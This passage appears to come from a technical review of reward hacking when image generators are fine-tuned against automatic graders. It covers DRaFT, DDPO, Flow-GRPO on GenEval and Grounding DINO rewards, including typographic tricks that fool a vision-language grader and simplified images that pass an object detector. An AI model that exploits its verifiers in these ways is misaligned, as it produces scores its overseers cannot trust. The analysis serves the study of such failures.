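Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced a gradient method called DRaFT. The program generates an image x₀, computes its reward r, and then works backwards through the verifier and the generator to find how each of the generator's weights θ affects the reward:

∂r/∂θ = (∂r/∂x₀) · (∂x₀/∂θ).

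The first factor gives the change in each pixel that would raise the score, which is also what an attacker computes to make an adversarial example. The second factor describes how the pixels depend on the generator's weights, and it limits training to changes that the generator can make by adjusting those weights.

Clark and colleagues applied their method, DRaFT, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. Backpropagating through all 50 steps made the gradients explode, and backpropagating through only the last step gave the best reward for the compute used. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small matrices added to them, a common technique called LoRA. When the reward was a network that rates images for beauty, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues.

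Newer score-only methods have narrowed that gap. *DiffusionART* (2026) trained a video generator on reward values alone and improved both of its rewards in fewer updates than ReFL, an older gradient method similar to DRaFT. However, it generated eight videos per prompt, while ReFL generated one.

### Real strawberries and mice with cat fur

Clark and colleagues used an object detector, OWL-ViT, as the reward. It takes a text query, such as "strawberry", and returns boxes and scores for matching objects. In one experiment, the prompt was "a bowl of fruit" and the reward was the sum of the scores for strawberries. The bowls filled up with strawberries during training. In another experiment, the prompt asked for a farmers' market and training minimized the detections of people. Most of the original images had people in the background, and the final ones showed only vegetables.

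Both results look correct, although the only evidence is sample pictures. The market result is more surprising because the generator removed the people. Many published patches hide people from detectors, and drawing such a pattern on everyone's clothes would have earned the same reward.

Clark and colleagues also tried to fool a classifier. They prompted the model for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and gave a higher reward the more confidently ResNet-50 classified the image as a cat. The trained model gave the animals cat-like textures and left their shapes mostly unchanged. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies on texture, which is consistent with the textured patches that Yang and colleagues found using scores alone.

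The model didn't draw a cat, even though the reward took no account of the prompt and a real cat would have scored at least as well as a mouse with cat fur. This is probably because training reinforces whatever change is closest to what the model already draws. A bowl of fruit often contains a few strawberries, so adding more is easy. A prompt for a mouse almost never produces a cat, but changing the fur is a small step, and it was enough for this classifier. If that's right, training through the gradient leads to adversarial artifacts only when the trick is easier to reach from the original model than the correct content is.

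### What DDPO found from scores alone

Black and colleagues never used a gradient from the reward, and two of their runs still went wrong.

In the first experiment, the reward was the size of the image file after JPEG compression. The model learned to add sharp edges and high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses badly, and eventually its images had no recognizable content. Clark and colleagues ran a gradient version of this experiment, rewarding images that JPEG compression changed a lot. With too much training, their images also developed strong high-frequency texture and lost their content. One octopus had more than eight arms. The noise appeared both with and without the gradient, so the gradient doesn't explain it. Noisy images really do make large files, so the first experiment's reward was accurate and the noise wasn't a false accept, even though nobody wanted the images.

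The second failure did involve a fooled verifier, the vision-language model LLaVA, which graded images for prompts of the form "n animals". The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA treated such text as evidence of the requested number.

Security researchers call this a typographic attack. In the best-known example, a handwritten label stuck to an object makes the image classifier CLIP name whatever is written on the label. The turtle picture is an adversarial artifact by the definition used here, since no person would accept eight turtles as six because of a misspelled caption. It's unusual because a person can easily see why it works, and it would probably also work on other graders. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies typographic attacks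 on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

Black and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. To deal with over-optimization, they inspected each model's images and chose the last version saved before the images deteriorated. This works when over-optimization produces noise, but it would work less well if the model learned a trick that left the rest of the picture intact.

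### Sharp reward surfaces

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose an explanation of when gradient training goes wrong. One can picture a reward model's score as the height of a surface over all possible images. Where the surface is sharp, a tiny change to the pixels changes the score a lot. Kim and Sim argue that these are the places where the reward model is least reliable, and that a generator following the gradient climbs straight towards them. They measure sharpness by how far the score can fall within a small distance ρ of an image, averaged over many images:

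S = average of [ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ.

Finding the true minimum would be slow, so they take a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the score falls fastest. Their remedy is to train on the score at the end of that step:

r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ·∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖).

An image on a narrow spike in the reward has a high r but a low r_flat, while an image on a broad plateau scores about the same on both. The method does something similar with the generator's weights, computing each update from weights shifted in the direction that most lowers the reward.

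To test the explanation, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, and tracked the sharpness along with scores from two other preference models. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are limited evidence because they were measured over the course of training, when sharpness could rise and quality could fall without one causing the other. PickScore is also not very independent of HPSv2, since both are fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H.

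The next table shows results on DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, with and without the flattened reward. All four methods follow the reward's gradient but train through different denoising steps. HPSv2.1 is the training reward, and the other two scores are held out.

| Method | Flattened reward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
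| DRaFT-LV | no | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV | yes | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | no | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp | yes | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | no | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL | yes | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |
| DRTune | no | 30.63 | 21.34 | 0.477 |
| DRTune | yes | 31.16 | 21.52 | 0.540 |

Without flattening, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp raised the training reward while PickScore fell slightly, a mild case of reward hacking. With flattening, every score improved for every method. The improvements were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where flattening raised ReFL's PickScore from 22.38 to 22.51. The original model scored 22.45.

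It's less clear that flattening works by preventing reward hacking. If it mainly removed false gains, the training reward should have stayed level or fallen, but it rose in every case, by more than four points for AlignProp. Some of the benefit may come from better optimization in general. ReFL without flattening and DRTune with it reached almost the same training reward (31.08 and 31.16) and almost the same held-out scores. This is weak evidence because the two methods differ in other ways, but testing whether flattening prevents reward hacking requires comparisons at equal reward. Kim and Sim also ran a small study with 17 human raters, which they regard as supporting evidence only.

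They tested preference models, not detectors or text readers, and used only gradient-based training. They leave for later work whether flattening would help policy optimization.

### Direct comparisons of the two methods

The best evidence that training on scores is safer comes from Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with several methods, using 1.5 million prompts. The gradient-based methods, DRaFT and ReFL, often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. DRaFT and the researchers' own score-only method raised the reward from 0.170 to similar levels, 0.818 and 0.845. But on a separate aesthetic score, DRaFT fell from 5.783 to 5.645, while the score-only method rose to 5.918. ReFL reached the highest reward, 1.290, yet human raters ranked its images below those from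 both other methods.

However, the score-only method had a second term in its loss that kept training the model on ordinary captioned images. Zhang and colleagues added this term to prevent over-optimization, and it may explain part of the difference.

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of the gradient. Their method uses only scores. It generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and trains the generator towards

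ΔR·Δx,

where Δx is the difference between the two images and ΔR the difference between their rewards. This always points from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one, so it serves as a rough estimate of the gradient. The researchers then swapped in the true gradient and left the rest of the method as it was. The reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. The table gives the highest score each version reached on a separate benchmark of prompt alignment.

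| Training signal | Best alignment score |
|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, scores only | 79.56 |
| Paired images, scores only | 84.25 |
| Paired images, true reward gradient | 83.73 |
| True gradient, also backpropagated through the sampling steps | 68.78 |

Using the true gradient made almost no difference. If access to the gradient were dangerous in itself, the third row should be clearly worse than the second, assuming the artifacts affect prompt alignment. Backpropagating through the sampling steps did much worse, possibly because training was unstable, a problem Clark and colleagues also had when they backpropagated through many steps.

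Score-only training had its own problems when McAllister and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO for a long time without a KL penalty. Grid-like patterns appeared in the images, disappeared and came back. They call this reward hacking, but their explanation is closer to drift. Each Flow-GRPO update contains a lot of random change that doesn't affect the reward, and this slowly pushes the images in arbitrary directions. Since the patterns went away again, they probably lowered the reward slightly, so an artifact in a trained model's images doesn't prove that the verifier rewarded it.

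The distorted tennis rackets that Hong and colleagues saw also came from reinforcement learning. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that reward hacking should be expected from both kinds of training, because any method that maximizes only the expected reward favours a generator that produces just the few highest-scoring images. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly switching off up to 95% of the connections in their aesthetic model during training, but the images still collapsed to near-copies of one another. The same argument explains this failure, since the random switching only defines a new reward with its own maximum.

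That argument is about where training would end if it ran forever with no restraint. Actual runs stop much earlier, so it matters how quickly each method can find a false accept.

### How often sampling produces a false accept

Policy optimization can only reinforce images that the generator has produced. If each image has probability p of being a false accept, a group of 24 contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁴, or roughly 24p when p is small.

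| Rate of false accepts | Groups of 24 with at least one | Expected number in 50,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | about 1,190 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% | about 120 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0024% | about 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000024% | about 0.001 |

Fifty thousand groups is realistic for a long run. McAllister and colleagues generated up to 864,000 images per run, which would fill 36,000 groups of 24. At that scale, a trick that occurs once in 10,000 images will appear many times during training, but one that occurs once in a billion will almost certainly never appear. A gradient method avoids this limit because it computes which pixel changes would raise the score, so it can move towards an image that the generator has never produced.

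When a false accept does occur, the update can be large. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and one image in the group of 24 passes. The mean reward is 1/24 and the standard deviation is about 0.20, so the passing image gets an advantage of about +4.8, whether or not it is correct, and each of the others gets about −0.21.

How strongly training reinforces a false accept depends on how many other images in its group pass. With k passing images in a group of G, each one gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). This is +1 if half the images pass, but only +0.21 if 23 of 24 pass. Suppose the generator draws the requested content correctly in 1% of images and produces a false accept in 0.01%. Training then reinforces about a hundred correct images for every false accept, and once the model has learned to draw the content correctly, a false accept gets almost no advantage. The risk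 is greatest on prompts where the model hardly ever succeeds, because a false accept may be the only passing image in its group, which gives it an advantage of +4.8 in a group of 24. Counting may have been such a case for DDPO, since older image generators counted poorly.

The table also treats each prompt separately. This is too optimistic, because tricks may spread between prompts as real skills do. For example, Black and colleagues saw images improve for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", although the original model had never succeeded on them.

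### Why graded scores weaken this protection

The arithmetic assumes a reward of 0 or 1, but many rewards are graded. For instance, Zhang and colleagues also trained on an object detector, using its average confidence over all the objects named in the prompt as the reward. As in the patch searches, a graded reward lets training reach a false accept in small steps.

Suppose the detector reports a tie only when three features occur together, and each feature appears by chance in one image in 1,000. If the features are independent, all three occur together in one image in a billion, and training on a pass/fail reward would never find the pattern. Now suppose that each feature alone raises the detector's confidence a little and that the reward is this confidence. The first feature appears in about 2.4% of groups, and training makes it more common. Once most images have it, the second feature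 separates the best image from the rest, and later the third does.

Even tiny score differences can produce a strong training signal, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If 23 images have a confidence of 0.02 and one has 0.05, that one gets an advantage of +4.8, the same as if it had passed and the others had failed. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". The magnified differences may be noise, and the model over-optimizes for them. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs and trains on the preferences rather than the raw scores.

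With a graded score, policy optimization in effect estimates the gradient that DRaFT computes. DDPO's update is an average of

r(x₀, c) · Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

over many generated images, where c is the prompt and the sum runs over the denoising steps. It pushes the generator towards the random choices that happened to score well, much as the evolution strategy of Lapid and colleagues did with its patches. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses an estimate of the same kind to attack image classifiers through their scores, and needed an additional technique once the classifier revealed only its top few classes. This also makes sense of the result that McAllister and colleagues got when they swapped in the true gradient. Their rewards were graded, so the scores already contained most of the information.

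The one remaining difference is how the two methods respond to narrow spikes in the reward. A gradient estimated from sampled scores averages the reward over the images that the random noise produces, so a spike much narrower than that spread barely affects it. The true gradient at a single image can point straight up such a spike. Score-only training should therefore be less exposed to the sharp regions that Kim and Sim describe, although none of these studies measured that directly. It has no such advantage against false accepts that cover a broad range of images, which seem to include the ones that matter most here. Cat fur works on many animals, and "sixx" worked despite being misspelled.

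A strict pass/fail verdict has no useful gradient, because almost every small change to the pixels leaves it the same. Training through the gradient therefore requires a graded score, while policy optimization works with either a graded score or a pass/fail verdict. So part of the safety that people credit to score-only training may come from pass/fail rewards, and a run that uses raw detector confidence as its reward would lack that part.

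## Object detection as the reward: Flow-GRPO on the GenEval benchmark

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the GenEval checker. This is the best-documented run of reinforcement learning with an object detector as the reward. The model's score came close to the maximum, and the trained models are public, so other researchers could examine what had changed. The evidence suggests that the model mostly learned to draw what the prompts ask for, in a plainer and more repetitive style, though nearly all of that evidence comes from the detector that supplied the reward.

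### What the checker looks for

GenEval's detector is Mask2Former, a network trained on COCO. Besides a box and a confidence, it returns a mask marking each object's pixels. The benchmark tests six skills:

| Skill | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a carrot and a couch |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four benches |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a purple bear |
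| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a tie |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a black kite and a green bear |

To check an object's colour, the program crops the picture to the object's box, paints everything outside the object's mask grey, and uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to pick which of 11 colour words fits best.

Ghosh and colleagues describe some images that the checker handles badly. The colour check can go wrong on objects with holes, because the mask may include whatever is visible through them. The detector can draw a single box around overlapping objects of the same kind, which makes the count wrong. It is also less accurate on clip art, because it was trained on photographs. A generator can therefore raise its score legitimately by drawing solid objects that stand apart, but switching from photographic images to flat drawings should lower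 its score.

### The graded reward

The official benchmark scores each image as a pass or a fail. Flow-GRPO's reward uses the same detections but gives partial credit, and Zhang and Liu worked out the details from the released code. The credit for each kind of object in the prompt is the counting reward given earlier, 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, which is negative if the detector finds more than twice the requested number. The credit for a colour is the fraction of the requested objects that have it. The credit for a spatial relation is 1 if it holds. The reward is the mean of these credits. The next table shows the calculation for "a photo of a dog right of a tie". Its last two columns give the share of images at each reward level over all 100 relation prompts.

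| What the detector finds | Credits | Reward | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog, one tie, the dog on the right | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| One dog, one tie, another arrangement | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| One dog, no tie | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Three dogs, one tie | −1, 1, 0 | 0 (or below) | 21.7% | 0.5% |

The second row has four credits because the released code records both a 0 and a 1 when a relation fails. If it recorded only the 0, the reward would be 2/3. An image with three dogs and no tie would score −1/3.

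In a group of 24 images with roughly the original model's proportions, four would have a reward of 1, six 0.75, nine 1/3 and five 0. The GRPO formula gives these advantages of about +1.5, +0.8, −0.4 and −1.4. Training therefore reinforces images with both objects in the wrong arrangement, though less strongly than it reinforces fully correct images. If no image in the group has the right arrangement, training on the group can teach the model to draw one dog and one tie, but not where to put them.

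The detector's confidence changes this reward only when it crosses a threshold. A faint pattern that raises the confidence in "tie" from 0.02 to 0.05 has no effect on the reward, so training mostly can't reach a false accept by the gradual route described in the previous section. But if a pattern pushes the confidence over the threshold, the reward rises immediately. In an image with one dog, a falsely detected tie raises it from 1/3 to at least 0.75, even if the tie is in the wrong place.

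### The rise from 0.63 to 0.95

Liu and colleagues generated training prompts from GenEval's own templates and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that only swapped the order of two objects. They trained most on the skills that the original model was worst at. Relations made up 41% of the prompts it trained on, and single objects none. These are the official scores:

| Skill | Original model | After Flow-GRPO |
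|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.84 overall.

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, noticed that the way Flow-GRPO adds randomness leaves visible noise in the images that the reward model scores. Their method, Flow-CPS, avoids the noise. It learned faster than Flow-GRPO, but in their experiments both ended at 0.97, slightly above the earlier score.

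*RAISE* (2026) reached 0.94 without additional training. It uses vision tools to help check images against the prompt's requirements, and keeps refining them. A generator can evidently score in this range without learning anything new if something else selects and improves its better attempts, so it is unclear how much Flow-GRPO's training added.

### What the original model could already do

Zhang and Liu answered this by giving the original model more attempts. They generated 32 images for each of the 553 GenEval prompts, using the same 32 seeds for the original and the trained model. None of these prompts was in the training set.

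They counted an image as correct only if its reward was exactly 1. This is stricter than the official rule, which usually allows extra objects. Under the strict rule, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.91. For the same images, the averages under the official rule were 0.64 and 0.94, close to the published figures.

The strict rule exaggerates some of the improvement. On single-object prompts, the strict score rose from 0.84 to 0.98, while the official score rose only from 0.98 to 1.00. Almost all of the gain in the strict score came from removing extra objects. Most people wouldn't call a second bench in the background a mistake when the prompt asks for "a photo of a bench", so here the model mainly adapted to how the reward counts objects.

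The study's main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 70%. Zhang and Liu then looked for the smallest k at which the original model's pass@k equals the trained model's pass@1. That number says how many original images one trained image is worth, provided the detector picks the best.

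| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Trained, pass@1 | Original images needed | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.94 | more than 128 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.79 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
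| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.91 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, choosing among 4 to 10 images from the original model gives the same success rate as one image from the trained model. Zhang and Liu call this "sharpening", meaning that the trained model does reliably what the original did occasionally. Attribute binding is a mixed case, because the trained model also solved a few prompts that the original had never solved.

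The original model had never been trained against this detector, but it already produced images that the detector accepted for 347 of the 353 prompts in those four skills. The trained model could reach its score just by producing such images more often. This sharpening makes it less necessary to explain the score by a trick that fools the detector. However, the detector may have wrongly accepted some of the original model's images, and training would reinforce those too.

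The overall figure of 31 images is misleading because it averages relations with the other five skills and describes none of the six. Picking the best of eight original images for each prompt recovers about 90% of the gain on those five skills but only 41% on relations.

### Spatial relations

For 31 of the 100 relation prompts, the original model failed all 32 attempts. The trained model solved all 31, and got them right 93% of the time on average. It did about as well on these as on the relation prompts the original could already solve. But on the other skills, prompts that were hard before training tended to stay harder afterwards.

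A model that fails a prompt in all 32 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 9%, so Zhang and Liu generated 128 images per relation prompt with the original model. It solved 20 of the 31 prompts it had previously failed at least once. The trained model got the remaining 11 right 92% of the time. Across all relation prompts, the original model solved 89% when the best of 128 images was counted, while the trained model solved 94% with a single image. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain "unlocking".

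The reward levels show that, on the 31 prompts, the original model drew both objects in 28% of the 128 images per prompt but arranged them as requested in only 5% of those. After training, it drew both in 95% of images and arranged them correctly in 98% of those. The original model could draw the objects but tended to arrange them in other ways. For "a book above a laptop", for example, it put a book on top of a laptop and often hid the laptop.

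To see when this ability appears, Zhang and Liu did their own smaller training run on relation prompts, using 60 of the 80 object classes. The table shows the success rate on test prompts for objects that were included in training and objects that were not.

| Images used in training | Both objects from practised classes | Both objects from unpractised classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
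| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Over the first 26,000 images, training helped about as much as one extra attempt would, and prompts that the original model had never solved barely improved. Those prompts began to improve later, starting with the ones that used practised objects. After 78,000 images, the success rate on these previously unsolved prompts was 0.45 for practised objects and 0.14 when both objects were unpractised. An early rise in reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning something new. This was a single run on one graphics processor, and Zhang and Liu don't know why progress stalled after 78,000 images.

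### Whether the detector was fooled

The trained model's gains on objects it hadn't practised are also evidence against class-specific adversarial artifacts. The patches that Braunegg and colleagues made each targeted one class, and a texture that a detector mistakes for a tie shouldn't raise the score for a toaster. If the model had learned a separate trick for each class, its gains should have disappeared on classes missing from training. Liu and colleagues ran a larger version of the same test, training on 60 classes and testing on the other 20. The overall score rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and the position score from 0.26 to 0.84. Their model also improved at drawing five or six objects, from 0.13 to 0.48, after training only on two to four.

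It is harder to interpret why the model does better on the classes it practised than on those it didn't. Class-specific tricks could account for part of the difference. Zhang and Liu suggest instead that the model partly learns to place each kind of object separately. This seems more likely, because the original model could already draw most of these objects.

Other graders provide some evidence that the images really improved. Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations. Its score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for two-dimensional spatial relations and from 0.593 to 0.675 for numbers of objects, while its texture score slipped from 0.734 to 0.724. The benchmark checks spatial relations with another detector, UniDet, so the spatial score comes close to a test with a held-out verifier. In the APRICOT experiment, invented objects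 of a specific class usually failed to fool a second detector, so the large spatial gain is hard to explain by false accepts alone.

The model could still be simplifying its images, which should carry over to new classes and new detectors because almost any two objects are easier to detect when drawn apart on an empty background. Zhang and Liu measured how much the images for one prompt differ from each other, using DINOv2, a network that represents pictures as lists of numbers. The average distance fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. It fell almost as much among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the loss of variety isn't just due to fewer mistakes. In their sample pictures, each relation prompt produces nearly the same layout on every seed.

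The main weakness of the skill-wise study is that it used the same detector to supply the reward, grade the 32 images per prompt, and choose the best of the original model's attempts. Zhang and Liu had no people check the images, and Liu and colleagues relied on automatic measures. The sample pictures look right, but they can't show whether 1% or 10% of the images that pass are false accepts.

### The purple bear

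In the purple bear example mentioned earlier, the checker rejected all 128 of the original model's purple toys because COCO has separate classes for "bear" and "teddy bear". When Zhang and Liu scored the sampled toys as teddy bears, they all passed.

The model trained with a KL penalty still drew the toy and failed on all 32 seeds. The model trained without the penalty passed on every seed, but it drew the animal in one pale style, on a uniform background and in almost the same composition each time. Zhang and Liu explain that the penalty discourages changes to how the model interprets a word. Success on relation prompts doesn't help here, because the problem is the meaning of "bear", not how the model generally arranges objects.

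This is correct content in a simplified style, one of the four outcomes. The prompt asked for a purple bear and the image shows one, so the detector made no false detection. The reason for the simplified style is less certain. Every image from this model has the pale background, including those that fail, so it may be a side effect of unrestrained training rather than something that helped the detector.

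The score nevertheless overstates the improvement, because a purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the prompt. If toy bears count, all the images were correct both before and after training, and the pass rate rose from 0% to 100% only because the detector had wrongly rejected the earlier ones. The change should count as progress only if "bear" must mean the animal.

Two similar prompts had different results. For "a brown orange", the original model drew an ordinary orange-coloured fruit, while the model trained without the KL penalty drew a dried slice and passed on 31 of 32 seeds. This is a real improvement because the original picture had the wrong colour. For "a black kite and a green bear", all three models drew the kite as a bird and failed every time. A black kite is a species of bird, but COCO's "kite" is the toy. The detector's categories therefore rule out a valid reading of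 the prompt, and training hasn't made the models draw the toy instead.

### Training without the KL penalty

As described earlier, leaving out the penalty didn't change the GenEval score that Liu and colleagues reached, but it lowered an automatic rating of image quality. That rating came from DrawBench prompts, which have little in common with GenEval's. Several other scores on them fell too:

| Score on DrawBench | Original model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
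|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Three of the four scores rose slightly with the penalty, while all four fell below the original model's without it. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early, since the penalized model reaches the same reward after longer training. They also acknowledge that some prompts still showed occasional reward hacking.

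Zhang and Liu found that the two versions had similar GenEval averages under the strict rule, 0.91 with the penalty and 0.92 without, but their success rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts. The version without the penalty did better on 62 of these and worse on 55. The table gives the number of correct images out of 32 for a few of the 117.

| Prompt | Original model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
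|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| an orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

Ten prompts fell more than 0.1 below the original model without the penalty, but only one did with it. Collapse onto a single composition probably explains some of these extremes. If nearly every seed leads to the same picture, the model passes or fails almost every time, depending on whether that picture is right.

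Wang and Yu fared worse without the penalty on GenEval, reporting "significant performance degradation or model collapse" both with Flow-GRPO and with their own sampling method. Yet they list final scores of 0.95 and 0.94 for the runs without it, presumably the best scores those runs reached before they deteriorated. For their own method, they chose a penalty weight of 0.001, a fortieth of what Liu and colleagues used. The weight a run needs evidently depends on its other settings.

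### Flat images from FLUX.1

A larger model, FLUX.1-dev, deteriorated more visibly. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval reward. At a score of 0.85, the images had lost most of their detail, and at 0.89 they were "almost flat drawings". The examples still received full marks from the checker.

Wang and colleagues propose their own method, GDRO, as a remedy. It generates and scores 16 images per prompt before training, then trains the model to favour the higher-scoring ones without generating more. They measured the damage with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images from 1 to 5.

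| Model | GenEval | Alignment with prompt | Coherence | Style | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.618 | 3.297 | 3.619 | 3.238 | 0.465 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.852 | 3.436 | 3.532 | 3.114 | 0.476 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.893 | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.086 | 0.464 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.852 | 3.428 | 3.575 | 3.165 | 0.515 |

The alignment rating kept rising while the pictures got emptier. Wang and colleagues explain that GenEval prompts describe only objects and their attributes, so a picture can lose everything else and still match the prompt. A second grader for prompt alignment therefore wouldn't have detected the problem.

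They calculate the corrected score as

r(û − 3) + 0.2,

where r is the GenEval score and û the average of coherence and style. By this measure, the Flow-GRPO model with a score of 0.89 is no better than the one before training. That conclusion depends heavily on subtracting 3. The average rating fell from 3.43 to 3.30, or about 4%, but after the subtraction it fell by 31%. The formula is useful for spotting a trend, but it says little about whether a person would prefer the trained model. Wang and colleagues did ask people to compare images, but only for text rendering.

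These images fit the definition of verifier-friendly simplification, except that flat drawings ought to be harder for GenEval's detector. Perhaps the reward is higher for plain backgrounds, which have no surplus or overlapping objects, and the images lose photographic detail as a side effect. Drift may have contributed too. One could check by pasting the same objects onto plain and detailed backgrounds, in both photographic and flat styles, and comparing the detector's scores.

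GDRO lost less detail than Flow-GRPO at the same GenEval score, and took about 68 hours of processor time compared with Flow-GRPO's 250. But its coherence and style ratings also fell below the original model's. The loss of detail probably comes partly from the reward, since it occurred with two quite different training methods.

### Stronger generators and an ageing detector

Ghosh and colleagues' measurements already showed a wider gap between GenEval and the more lenient human raters for the better generator, IF-XL. Human acceptance exceeded the GenEval score by 11 points for IF-XL and by 7 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

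The gap between GenEval scores and human judgement has since widened to as much as 17.7 percentage points for current models, according to Kamath and colleagues. They attribute this to the COCO-trained detector and CLIP, which are both unreliable on images from recent generators. Their human study suggests that the best models already satisfy nearly all of GenEval's prompts, in which case the checker's errors on those models must be mostly false rejects. Their replacement, GenEval 2, has harder prompts and an evaluation method called Soft-TIFA, which combines separate judgements about the basic elements of each picture.

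This affects how to read the rise from 0.63 to 0.95. Suppose people would have accepted 75% of the original model's images and 95% of the trained model's. The real improvement would then be 20 points instead of 32, and the other 12 would come from drawing correct objects in a way the detector recognizes. The 75% and 95% acceptance rates are invented, because no one has published human judgements for this pair of models. Scores for spatial relations are probably less affected than those for other skills, because the original model often put objects in the wrong place.

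The problem is more serious for a stronger generator. If people already accept nearly every image but the detector rejects one in six, the generator has few real mistakes left to correct. Training on that detector would then mostly teach it to avoid false rejections by drawing plain, well-separated objects that resemble COCO's examples of a bear or a kite.

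## Grounding DINO as the reward, and malformed objects it accepts

GenEval's detector recognizes only 80 classes, so it can't grade a prompt that asks for a fabric hat. Grounding DINO can, because it takes object names as text and searches the image for them. Hong and colleagues used it as a reward for Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, and compared it with three other rewards. The trained models often drew malformed objects, and Grounding DINO usually gave these the same score as intact ones. These are errors by Grounding DINO, but they differ from the errors that adversarial patches cause.

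### What each reward changed

The training prompts came from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), and each run lasted about 3,000 steps. The four rewards were Grounding DINO alone; HPS, a network that predicts which images people prefer; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer whether an image matches its prompt; and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Hong and colleagues tracked eight automatic scores during training, including DeQA, which rates image quality.

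| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects, flatter and less varied |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Much the same |
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | – | Still over-saturated |

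The other three scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS model's scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

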